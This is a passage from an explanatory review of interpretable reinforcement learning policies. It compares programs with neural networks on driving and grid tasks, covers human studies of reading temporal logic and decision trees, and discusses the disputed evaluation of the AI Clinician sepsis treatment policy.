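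The programs were slower than the networks, taking 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on Aalborg, but they steered much more smoothly. They were also more robust when Verma and colleagues blocked the two sensors the programs depend on. With each reading blocked half the time on the easier track, the network crashed after 21 m and the program after 1,976 m.

Verma and colleagues also proved some properties of the programs. For example, if the engine speed has changed very little over the last few readings, the acceleration cannot change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. They considered their network, with three layers of 600 units, too large for the verifiers of the time. But none of the proofs shows that the car stays on the track.

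### Whether programs cope better with new tracks

The most striking claim in the 2018 paper is that the programs completed all four tracks not used in training, while the networks crashed on every one. This seemed to confirm Garnelo and colleagues' argument that symbolic policies would carry over to new situations where networks are brittle.

Results a year later were more mixed. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) introduced PROPEL in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. The method alternates between letting a network improve on the current program and searching for a program that imitates the improved policy. They trained policies on each of five tracks, 25 times per track, and tested them on the other four. In 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test track, PROPEL's programs finished in most runs. The networks did so in 2, where they were faster than the programs. On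 two of the training tracks, however, most of the networks had not learned to finish a lap, so they would not be expected to finish one on a new track. Excluding those two training tracks leaves 12 pairings, of which the programs finished 5 and the networks 2.

The same experiments show how much a distilled policy depends on its teacher. Programs from the 2018 method and trees from VIPER crashed in the same share of runs as the networks they imitated, from 24% on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs, but it started from a simple hand-written controller. When it started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

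Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs of 2018 had coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. At each step, the reward in these experiments is

β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|

where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise drifting sideways and leaving the centre. The original experiments used β = 1. For a car on the centre line, going faster then increases the reward at any angle up to 45°. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which reduces the limit to about 27° and makes speed less attractive in bends. They left the network as a network and trained it on the new reward:

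| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Networks with β = 0.5 that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of the 13 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of the 4 |
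| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of the 4 |

Between 69% and 100% of the networks that had learned their training track completed each new track. This is good evidence that the 2018 networks failed mainly because the reward led them to drive too fast for sharper bends.

But 17 of the 30 networks never learned G-Track-1, and 11 of the 15 never learned Aalborg. At most a third of all the networks completed any given new track. Leaving out the failures is defensible, because a program distilled from a failed network would usually fail too, as the 2019 crash rates show. An engineer can also see whether a network has learned the training track, and discard it if not. But training a cautious network then takes several attempts. Someone also has to choose the cautious reward, which is easier after learning that the test tracks have sharper bends.

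Karel is a simple world in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier researchers had trained policies on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares and tested them on grids of 100 × 100. Programs from a method called LEAPS often still worked on the large grids, and networks mostly failed. Those networks had either seen the whole grid or used a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a small network that saw only what the programs could see, the squares next to the robot, plus the robot's last action. The average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect, were:

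| Task | LEAPS programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Small network with the programs' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The small network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two more. No method worked in Harvester. A robot that senses only its neighbouring squares can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. If a network is given the whole grid, it can learn patterns that hold only for the grids it trained on. So the programs had generalised well at least partly because their language restricted their input, and a designer can restrict a network's input in the same way.

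In a third test, a car has to get out of a parking space tighter than any in training. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of 15 networks did. But neither the programs nor the networks were reliable, with average success rates of 16% and 18%.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks undervalue programs, because simple networks can do well on them too. They want tests that require something networks struggle to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to visit. As an illustration, they built a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough. A network with memory averaged 0.09 even on the small mazes it trained on. A search that used a language model to write programs found breadth-first search, a textbook method for shortest paths, and scored 1.00 on mazes of both sizes. This was a single run. It shows that a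 program can express a general solution, but the comparison with the network is not fair, because the program could read the whole map and the position of the goal, while the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the squares around it.

They also point out that programs may be easier to read and verify, regardless of how they perform on new tracks. This is the advantage that matters for verifiability, and the dispute does not affect it. The dispute does mean that an engineer cannot assume a policy will behave well in new conditions just because it is written as a program.

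### Mining rules to test a network

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, extract rules from a network to test it, whereas distillation is normally meant to replace the network. Their system, LEGIBLE, uses 600 of the network's games to find rules about what the network does or avoids in common situations, without trying to describe the whole policy. It keeps a rule only if the rule agrees with the network at least 90% of the time and applies in at least 1% of cases.

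One such rule from the maze game Pac-Man is "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". LEGIBLE then generalises the rule using knowledge about the game that people supply. Pac-Man's world works the same way in every direction, so the rule should also hold for east, south and west. On a motorway, a rule about changing to the left lane should have a counterpart for the right. Software testers use such relations when they do not know the correct output of a program but know how it should change with the input.

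Finally, LEGIBLE enforces the generalised rules while the network plays. If the rules recommend exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise LEGIBLE blocks the actions that the rules forbid, and the network chooses among the rest. If the agent earns significantly more reward with the rules than without them, the network must have handled some of the related situations badly. In two Pac-Man levels, enforcing the rule about walls in all four directions raised the score. Walking into a wall wastes a move, and the networks had not fully learned to avoid this in every direction.

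LEGIBLE tests a statement about the agent by changing what the agent does, which is the kind of experiment Atrey and colleagues asked for. Tappler and colleagues applied it to networks in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks and found weaknesses in all 11 environments. They report that 5% to 24% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, but in their tables the range for LEGIBLE is 5% to 16%, and the 24% comes from a comparison method that enforced random rules. Random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the driving tasks and fewer in the other eight environments. LEGIBLE's lowest rate, 5%, is about what chance could produce, because the researchers accepted any improvement that had less than a 5% probability of arising by luck.

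The gains from combining useful rules are more convincing. In the full-sized Pac-Man level, the average score rose from 1,591 to 2,014, whereas training the network for twice as long gave a score of 1,552. In one motorway task, the rules raised the reward from 48 to 194, while longer training raised it to 74. At a simulated intersection, the rules hardly helped.

When LEGIBLE finds a weakness, the rule and the symmetry together describe it, whereas a failed test on its own shows only that the agent did badly somewhere. But the method can find only faults that break a relation someone has thought of, in situations that resemble ones the network already handles well. A network with the same fault in all four directions would pass. When no rule applies, the network still chooses the action, and the rules do not explain why.

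## Tests of whether people can read the rules

Researchers who build symbolic policies often say that people can understand them, but few have tested this. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that earlier work claimed people find decision trees easier to interpret than opaque policies, but ran no human experiments.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for experiments on whether people can read temporal logic, a notation for specifying what a system must do over time. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in this notation. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none used it in its method. Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment.

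### Judging a specification

They used signal temporal logic, in which each requirement can have a time limit. Its two main operators are G ("globally"), which means always, and F ("finally"), which means at least once. A specification for the braking car might be

G[0,10](d > 0) ∧ F[0,10](v = 0)

The brackets give the time window in seconds, and ∧ means "and". The car meets this specification if its distance to the obstacle stays above zero for the next ten seconds and it stops at some point in that time. The specification leaves open when the car brakes, so very different policies could comply.

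Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, most of them from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. After some training and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each case showed a starting position and a specification that restricted blue's moves. Participants chose one of three answers:

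- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan that meets it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because blue can meet it and still lose.

A made-up case shows why this is difficult. Suppose blue starts at home and has to satisfy

G[0,30](clear of red) ∧ F[0,20](at flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home)

This seems to cover everything, but blue is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the last part. It could walk to the flag and stay there, so the third answer is correct. To fix the specification, its author has to put one F inside another:

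G[0,30](clear of red) ∧ F[0,20](at flag ∧ F[0,10](at home))

Blue now has to get home within 10 steps of being at the flag. If the flag were 25 steps away, no plan could meet either version, and the second answer would be correct.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as text and some as trees. The first two parts of the made-up specification might look like this:

| Format | What the participant reads |
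|---|---|
| Formula | G[0,30](clear of red) ∧ F[0,20](at flag) |
| Text | At every step from 0 to 30, blue is clear of red, and at some step from 0 to 20, blue is at the flag. |
| Tree | Is blue clear of red at every step from 0 to 30? If not, the plan breaks the specification. If so, is blue at the flag at some step from 0 to 20? If so, the plan meets the specification, and if not, it breaks it. |

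On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called all of them valid would have scored about 50%. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to try.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation, because the text contained none. The length of the specifications, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either. Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden an effect of length.

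Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved system can fail.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.28. The 13 participants who were familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

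In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), Siu and new colleagues then tested whether a standard teaching technique would help. For each of ten specifications, the 55 participants only had to decide whether blue would always win. Two groups also had to justify their answers by drawing routes on the map. They had to draw three winning routes that met a specification to call it valid, but only one losing route that met it to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

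| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specification only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Also drew routes, without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Also drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The figures exclude eight people who gave up. All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them could easily be due to chance. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test offered only two answers. People were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications this time.

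The routes participants drew suggest what went wrong. In the group without feedback, when a specification allowed blue to lose, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than people who correctly rejected it. They understood the restrictions well enough to follow them, but three winning routes do not rule out a losing one. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for ways it could get caught. An automatic solver searches for counterexamples in much the same way, as in Bastani and colleagues' proof for toy Pong. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could generate such borderline cases and show them to people checking a specification.

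Most of these participants were new to the notation, and neither experiment gave them more than one session to learn it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of people with more experience. These tests used linear temporal logic, an older version of the notation without numerical time limits. The participants were two classes of students who had learned it and 29 researchers who had worked with it. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

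The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". For the braking car, the two formulas would be

G(near → brake)

near → brake

where the arrow means "if … then". Under the upper formula, the car must brake whenever an obstacle is near. The lower one applies only to the first moment, so a car that brakes for an obstacle at the start and then drives into the next one satisfies it. A verifier would correctly report that the car meets this specification.

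The operator U ("until") also misled many people. The formula "brake U stopped" requires the car to keep braking until it has stopped, and to stop eventually. About half of one class of students and some of the researchers overlooked the second requirement.

This weakens the argument that people do not need to understand a policy if a computer has proved that it meets a specification. The specification may be much shorter than the policy, but its author can easily leave out one letter, and a reviewer may well approve the result.

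### Predicting what an agent will do

None of this shows that people cannot follow a symbolic policy. Someone validating a specification has to consider every route it allows, and there can be thousands. A policy usually gives one action for each state, which a reader can find by going through the rules in order. Even the trees in Siu and colleagues' experiment sorted complete plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rather than choosing actions as a policy does. Checking whether a policy is safe from every starting state is more like validating a specification, because the reader has to consider every route the policy could produce.

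In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could predict a simulated car's actions with and without a description of its policy. They recruited 231 people online and showed them four clips of the car on a three-lane road. After each clip, participants chose the car's next actions from five options and said how confident they were. They then repeated the task with a description of the policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements.

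Trees worked best. The researchers estimated that people with a tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than people with simplified text. To account for confidence, Tambwekar and colleagues also scored each answer from 0.2 to 1 by how confident the person was, made the score negative if the answer was wrong, and compared the totals with and without the description. For example, someone who first gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 and later the right one with 0.6 goes from −0.8 to 0.6, a gain of 1.4. On this measure, both trees and programs beat simplified text.

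However, participants rated simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. Those with little experience of computing also made better predictions with the text. One participant called the program "functionally useless". Participants' attitude to the car improved if an introductory video showed it reaching the finish rather than crashing, even though the same policy drove it in both videos.

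The best format therefore depends on the reader, and readers' preferences do not show which format they understand. In a simulated search and rescue task, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measures the two separately by asking participants whether an explanation is helpful and what the agent will do next.

The trees were also small. Tambwekar and colleagues took them from a collection that volunteers had written by filling in a 15-box template. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people can read larger trees distilled from a network, such as the 769-node tree for Atari Pong.

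Some experiments use a decision tree to explain one decision at a time. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a study in which people worked with a robot that judged whether each of 45 locations was dangerous and advised them on wearing protective gear. The robot had learned by reinforcement learning and built a decision tree to represent its current policy. One version explained its advice by giving the path through the tree. Another also reported how the tree had changed since the robot's last update, and a third gave no explanation. People who received both the path and the changes followed the advice more often and made more correct decisions than the other two groups. Either learning about the changes was especially useful, or people simply benefited from having more information.

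People may also need more than one kind of explanation to understand how a neural agent works. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 non-experts on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars that split the agent's predicted reward by type, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars show which kinds of future reward make up the total, while a single Q-value gives only the total.

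### Catching a mistake

A reviewer who can predict a policy's actions may still fail to notice that one of them is wrong. The largest test of this involved apartment prices rather than reinforcement learning. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

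People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In a later analysis, those who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them, but seeing the two-factor formula did not make them follow the model more closely.

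The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. Anyone who could see the formula could have found this flaw. But for the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who did not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

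The disadvantage of seeing the formula seems to come mainly from lack of attention. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they met the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note to some participants' screens pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

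The same could happen to someone supervising the braking car with its two-clause rule on a screen. At 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, the rule clearly does not require the car to brake yet, because 40 is more than 30. A supervisor busy checking this might not ask whether the car can stop within 40 m.

An engineer who reviews a policy in advance has more time, and looks for flaws in the rules instead of correcting one output after another. Marton and colleagues found one such flaw when they noticed that a tree for DistShift contained no reference to the goal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from INTERPRETER, a system that distils networks into short Python programs. One of the six tests in its Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle, which the researchers replaced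 with the height of the ball. The edited program played as well as before, and unlike the original it also coped with an opponent that stood still after returning the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had to retrain the agent when they fixed the same fault in 2024.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward did not encourage agents to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of the program to send the submarine up when a diver's recorded position is above zero. The share of games in which the submarine rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

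The people who made these repairs had built the system and already knew about both faults. Nobody has yet shown that engineers given an unfamiliar symbolic policy find more of its faults than engineers given a network and a good set of tests.

In another study by INTERPRETER's developers, 19 machine-learning practitioners compared its Pong policy with those of three other methods, including NUDGE, and rated INTERPRETER highest for interpretability and trust. The practitioners gave opinions and did not have to predict or correct anything, so the study does not show that they understood the program. The developers describe the study as limited.

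### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are too slow and expensive to compare thousands of policies, so Kohler and colleagues proposed two substitutes in 2025. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for a person's effort in working through a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. They applied both measures to about 40,000 policies, which they distilled from networks trained on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests can combine several inputs, and very small neural networks.

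Before measuring anything, they rewrote every policy as plain Python code with each calculation written out. Without this step, large and small policies of the same type received nearly the same scores, because software libraries hide most of the work. One of the rewritten policies drives the underpowered car in Mountain Car. It calculates three scores from the car's position p and speed v:

- accelerate left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
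- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- accelerate right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is rolling right at p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it accelerates right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it accelerates left.

Anyone with a calculator can repeat this for another state, so the policy is simulatable in Lipton's sense. But a reader has to try several states to see the idea behind it, which is roughly to push in the direction the car is already rolling. The time and size scores measure the effort of the calculation, not of finding that idea.

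Some evidence from people supports using time as a substitute. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work out the outputs of various models by hand, both for a given input and after a small change to it. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose. Kohler and colleagues did not test people. They argue that their measures are sound partly because the measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. They also found that computers took less time to prove properties of networks with better readability scores, but this does not show that people find those networks easier to read.

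Computing time and size can give different rankings of readability. Trees looked more readable than networks when judged by computing time, because a computer follows only one path through a tree for each decision. But a small network could look more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size, as Lipton's argument would suggest.

Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. The rewritten code calls its inputs s[0], s[1] and so on, and a policy would get the same scores whether these were speeds or the brightness of single pixels. The measures also leave out the reader's background, although Tambwekar and colleagues found that experience with computing affects which format works best. A short policy with a dangerous threshold also gets the same scores as one with a safe threshold.

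A short program can reproduce a simple rule exactly and still obscure it. INTERPRETER distilled an expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which applies three fixed amounts on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting, into a program with only five tests. The program reproduces every decision in the schedule, but one test checks whether a nitrogen figure minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5, a subtraction with no obvious meaning. An agronomist confirmed that the program's inputs make sense, but the original schedule is much easier to follow.

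### What readability costs in reward

If the two measures are at least roughly right, an engineer can use them to see how much reward a simpler policy gives up. For each task, Kohler and colleagues took the highest-earning distilled policy of each type and tested it on 100 new runs. No type was best on every task. A small network best balanced reward and readability in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and a tree did so in Pong.

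More readable policies did not always get less reward. In Lunar Lander, policies could become considerably simpler before their reward dropped. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can stop a policy from learning accidental details of its training data, which would help it in new situations.

Tasks with many inputs were harder. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a task's best policies would be, with about 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. None of the researchers' policies reached the 2,000 points needed to solve Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. The small neural networks also failed, so the problem was not specific to symbolic policies. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, so this result rests on few attempts.

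Some of those inputs may be unnecessary. INTERPRETER's developers removed inputs that never change during a game, which reduced Seaquest's inputs from 172 to 54 and helped them extract better programs.

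## Medical cases and the dispute over explanation

A hospital can't test a treatment policy on patients the way researchers can test a Pong policy by having it play another hundred games. Researchers usually estimate from old records what would have happened if doctors had followed the treatment policy. These estimates can be badly wrong, which makes it more important that doctors can examine a policy and notice its faults.

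The main example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, where fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, over 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors traditionally give fluids into a vein to keep average blood pressure above 65 mmHg. If fluids are not enough, they add vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about how much of each to give.

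### The AI Clinician and a deep alternative

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. The system, called the AI Clinician, learned from intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. The researchers summarised each four-hour period of a patient's stay as 48 values, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the periods into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state. In every state, the system could choose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not, and there were no other rewards.

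The AI Clinician treated no patients during training. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A program used these counts to calculate the expected reward of every treatment in every state, assuming the best choices afterwards. The resulting policy is a table with one recommended treatment per state, and it contains no neural network.

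Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had used a neural network for the same task:

| | AI Clinician | Deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | One of 750 clusters | 48 separate numbers |
| Policy | A table | A network with two hidden layers of 128 units |
| Treatments | 25 | 25 |
| Final reward | +100 or −100 | +15 or −15 |
| Earlier rewards | None | For changes in organ failure and lactate |

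In the deep version, the reward at each step is −0.125 times the change in an organ-failure score called SOFA, minus 2 × tanh(change in lactate). Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen, and tanh keeps large changes in it from dominating the reward. A small penalty also applies if the SOFA score stays the same above zero. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls by 0.5, the reward is 0.25 + 0.92 = 1.17. A doctor could read this formula without understanding the network, and might ask why a modest fall in lactate adds almost four times as much to the reward as a two-point improvement in organ function.

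Using the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

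But a value of 84.5 is hard to believe. If 8% of patients die, the average reward is 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 84, so the estimate implies a mortality of about 8%, or less after allowing for discounting. The actual hospital mortality of these patients was 16.4%. For the estimate to be right, better doses of two treatments would have had to halve deaths, although Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had all failed.

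### Why old records can mislead

The AI Clinician's score came from a form of importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have recommended. In its basic form, each patient's weight is a product over all the treatment decisions:

weight = product of (chance that the new policy gives this treatment) / (chance that doctors give it)

The policy's estimated value is the average of each patient's weight × reward. Suppose a patient had three treatment decisions, and doctors in the same situations choose the treatments this patient received 50%, 40% and 50% of the time. If the new policy always recommends the same treatments, the weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.4 × 1/0.5 = 10, so this patient counts as ten patients. If the policy recommends a different treatment for even one decision, the weight is 0.

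Few patients receive treatment that matches a policy's choices throughout a long stay. If the policy agreed with doctors on 60% of decisions, independently each time, it would match all 13 decisions in a stay for only 0.13% of patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this on a sepsis policy they had trained with 750 clusters. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had any weight in the evaluation. Those patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even when the policy always chose the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had any weight.

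Komorowski and colleagues knew about this problem, and evaluated a version of their policy that followed the recommendation 99% of the time and chose something else 1% of the time, which keeps every patient's weight above zero. But if the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 treatments, each has a chance of about 0.04%, and a single disagreement shrinks a patient's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, so the estimate still depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations.

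The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusually healthy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, the policy with the highest estimated value was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who matched it had received neither, mostly because they were less ill. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Across 500 versions of the model, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

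In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends plenty of drugs. The first point is right, and Gottesman and colleagues give the same explanation. The second is less convincing, because the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations could be unrepresentative in some other way.

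The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph, plotting mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. It had the expected U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. But a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment also gave U shapes, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the doses the policies could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the gap mainly measured how much a patient had received, and sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

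Estimating a policy's value by simulating patients avoids importance sampling but introduces its own bias. In a test by Gottesman and colleagues, a value of 50 would have meant that no patient died. The simulation estimated their policy's value at about 70, as if every patient had survived and also left intensive care within a day.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) adds a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Doctors may have based their decisions on something that the algorithm cannot see. Made-up figures show how a useful drug can then look harmful:

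| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 360 of 900 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The drug helps both groups, but an algorithm that could not tell them apart would learn to avoid it. In sepsis treatment this problem recurs at every decision, and no statistical test can confirm that the records include everything that mattered. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote both papers by Gottesman and colleagues, so people on both sides of the dispute accepted these limits.

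### What inspection caught and the scores had missed

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description and looked at what their version recommended for individual patients. One patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the policy recommended no treatment. The policy's estimated value was still well above that of the doctors' decisions.

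This finding is weaker evidence about the original system than it first appears, because Jeter and colleagues used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the finding came from a different model and a single, hand-picked case. The patient's doctors had left his or her blood pressure at about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little extra vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. Jeter and colleagues also wrongly treated importance sampling as part of the training. The AI Clinician learned from the table of transitions, and its developers used importance sampling to score the 500 versions and choose one.

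However, other researchers found similar faults. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that an almost untried treatment might be better. The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that doctors had used, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Its developers reported that in 237 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen no more than 5% of the time.

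In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of checking into a procedure. They looked for patients for whom the policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or was predicted to produce a surprisingly good outcome. They then used the model to simulate each patient's course and compared it with what actually happened. When they applied the procedure to earlier work on sepsis, they found that the policy tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because of small samples. The model also predicted that some patients would leave hospital while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible.

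The AI Clinician had these problems even though its policy is a readable table. The policy is simulatable in Lipton's narrow sense, since a person with enough time could find which of 750 clusters is nearest to a patient's data and look up the treatment. But each cluster is defined by 48 averages, 36,000 numbers in all, and no cluster has a name such as "low blood pressure despite fluids", so a doctor who looks up state 517 and finds treatment 8 cannot see why that treatment was chosen.

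The clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same data into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point. Policies from the later four runs agreed with the first on 26% of treatments, so a doctor who approved the first table would have learned little about the others. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

Some faults arise when the data is prepared, before the table is made. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 mmHg for an hour, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 72 for the next three hours. The four-hour average is 66.5, so the record shows a vasopressor given to someone with acceptable blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues warned that the system could learn from such records to give the drug to patients who do not need it. A reader of the finished table might notice the odd recommendation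 but could not trace it to the averaging.

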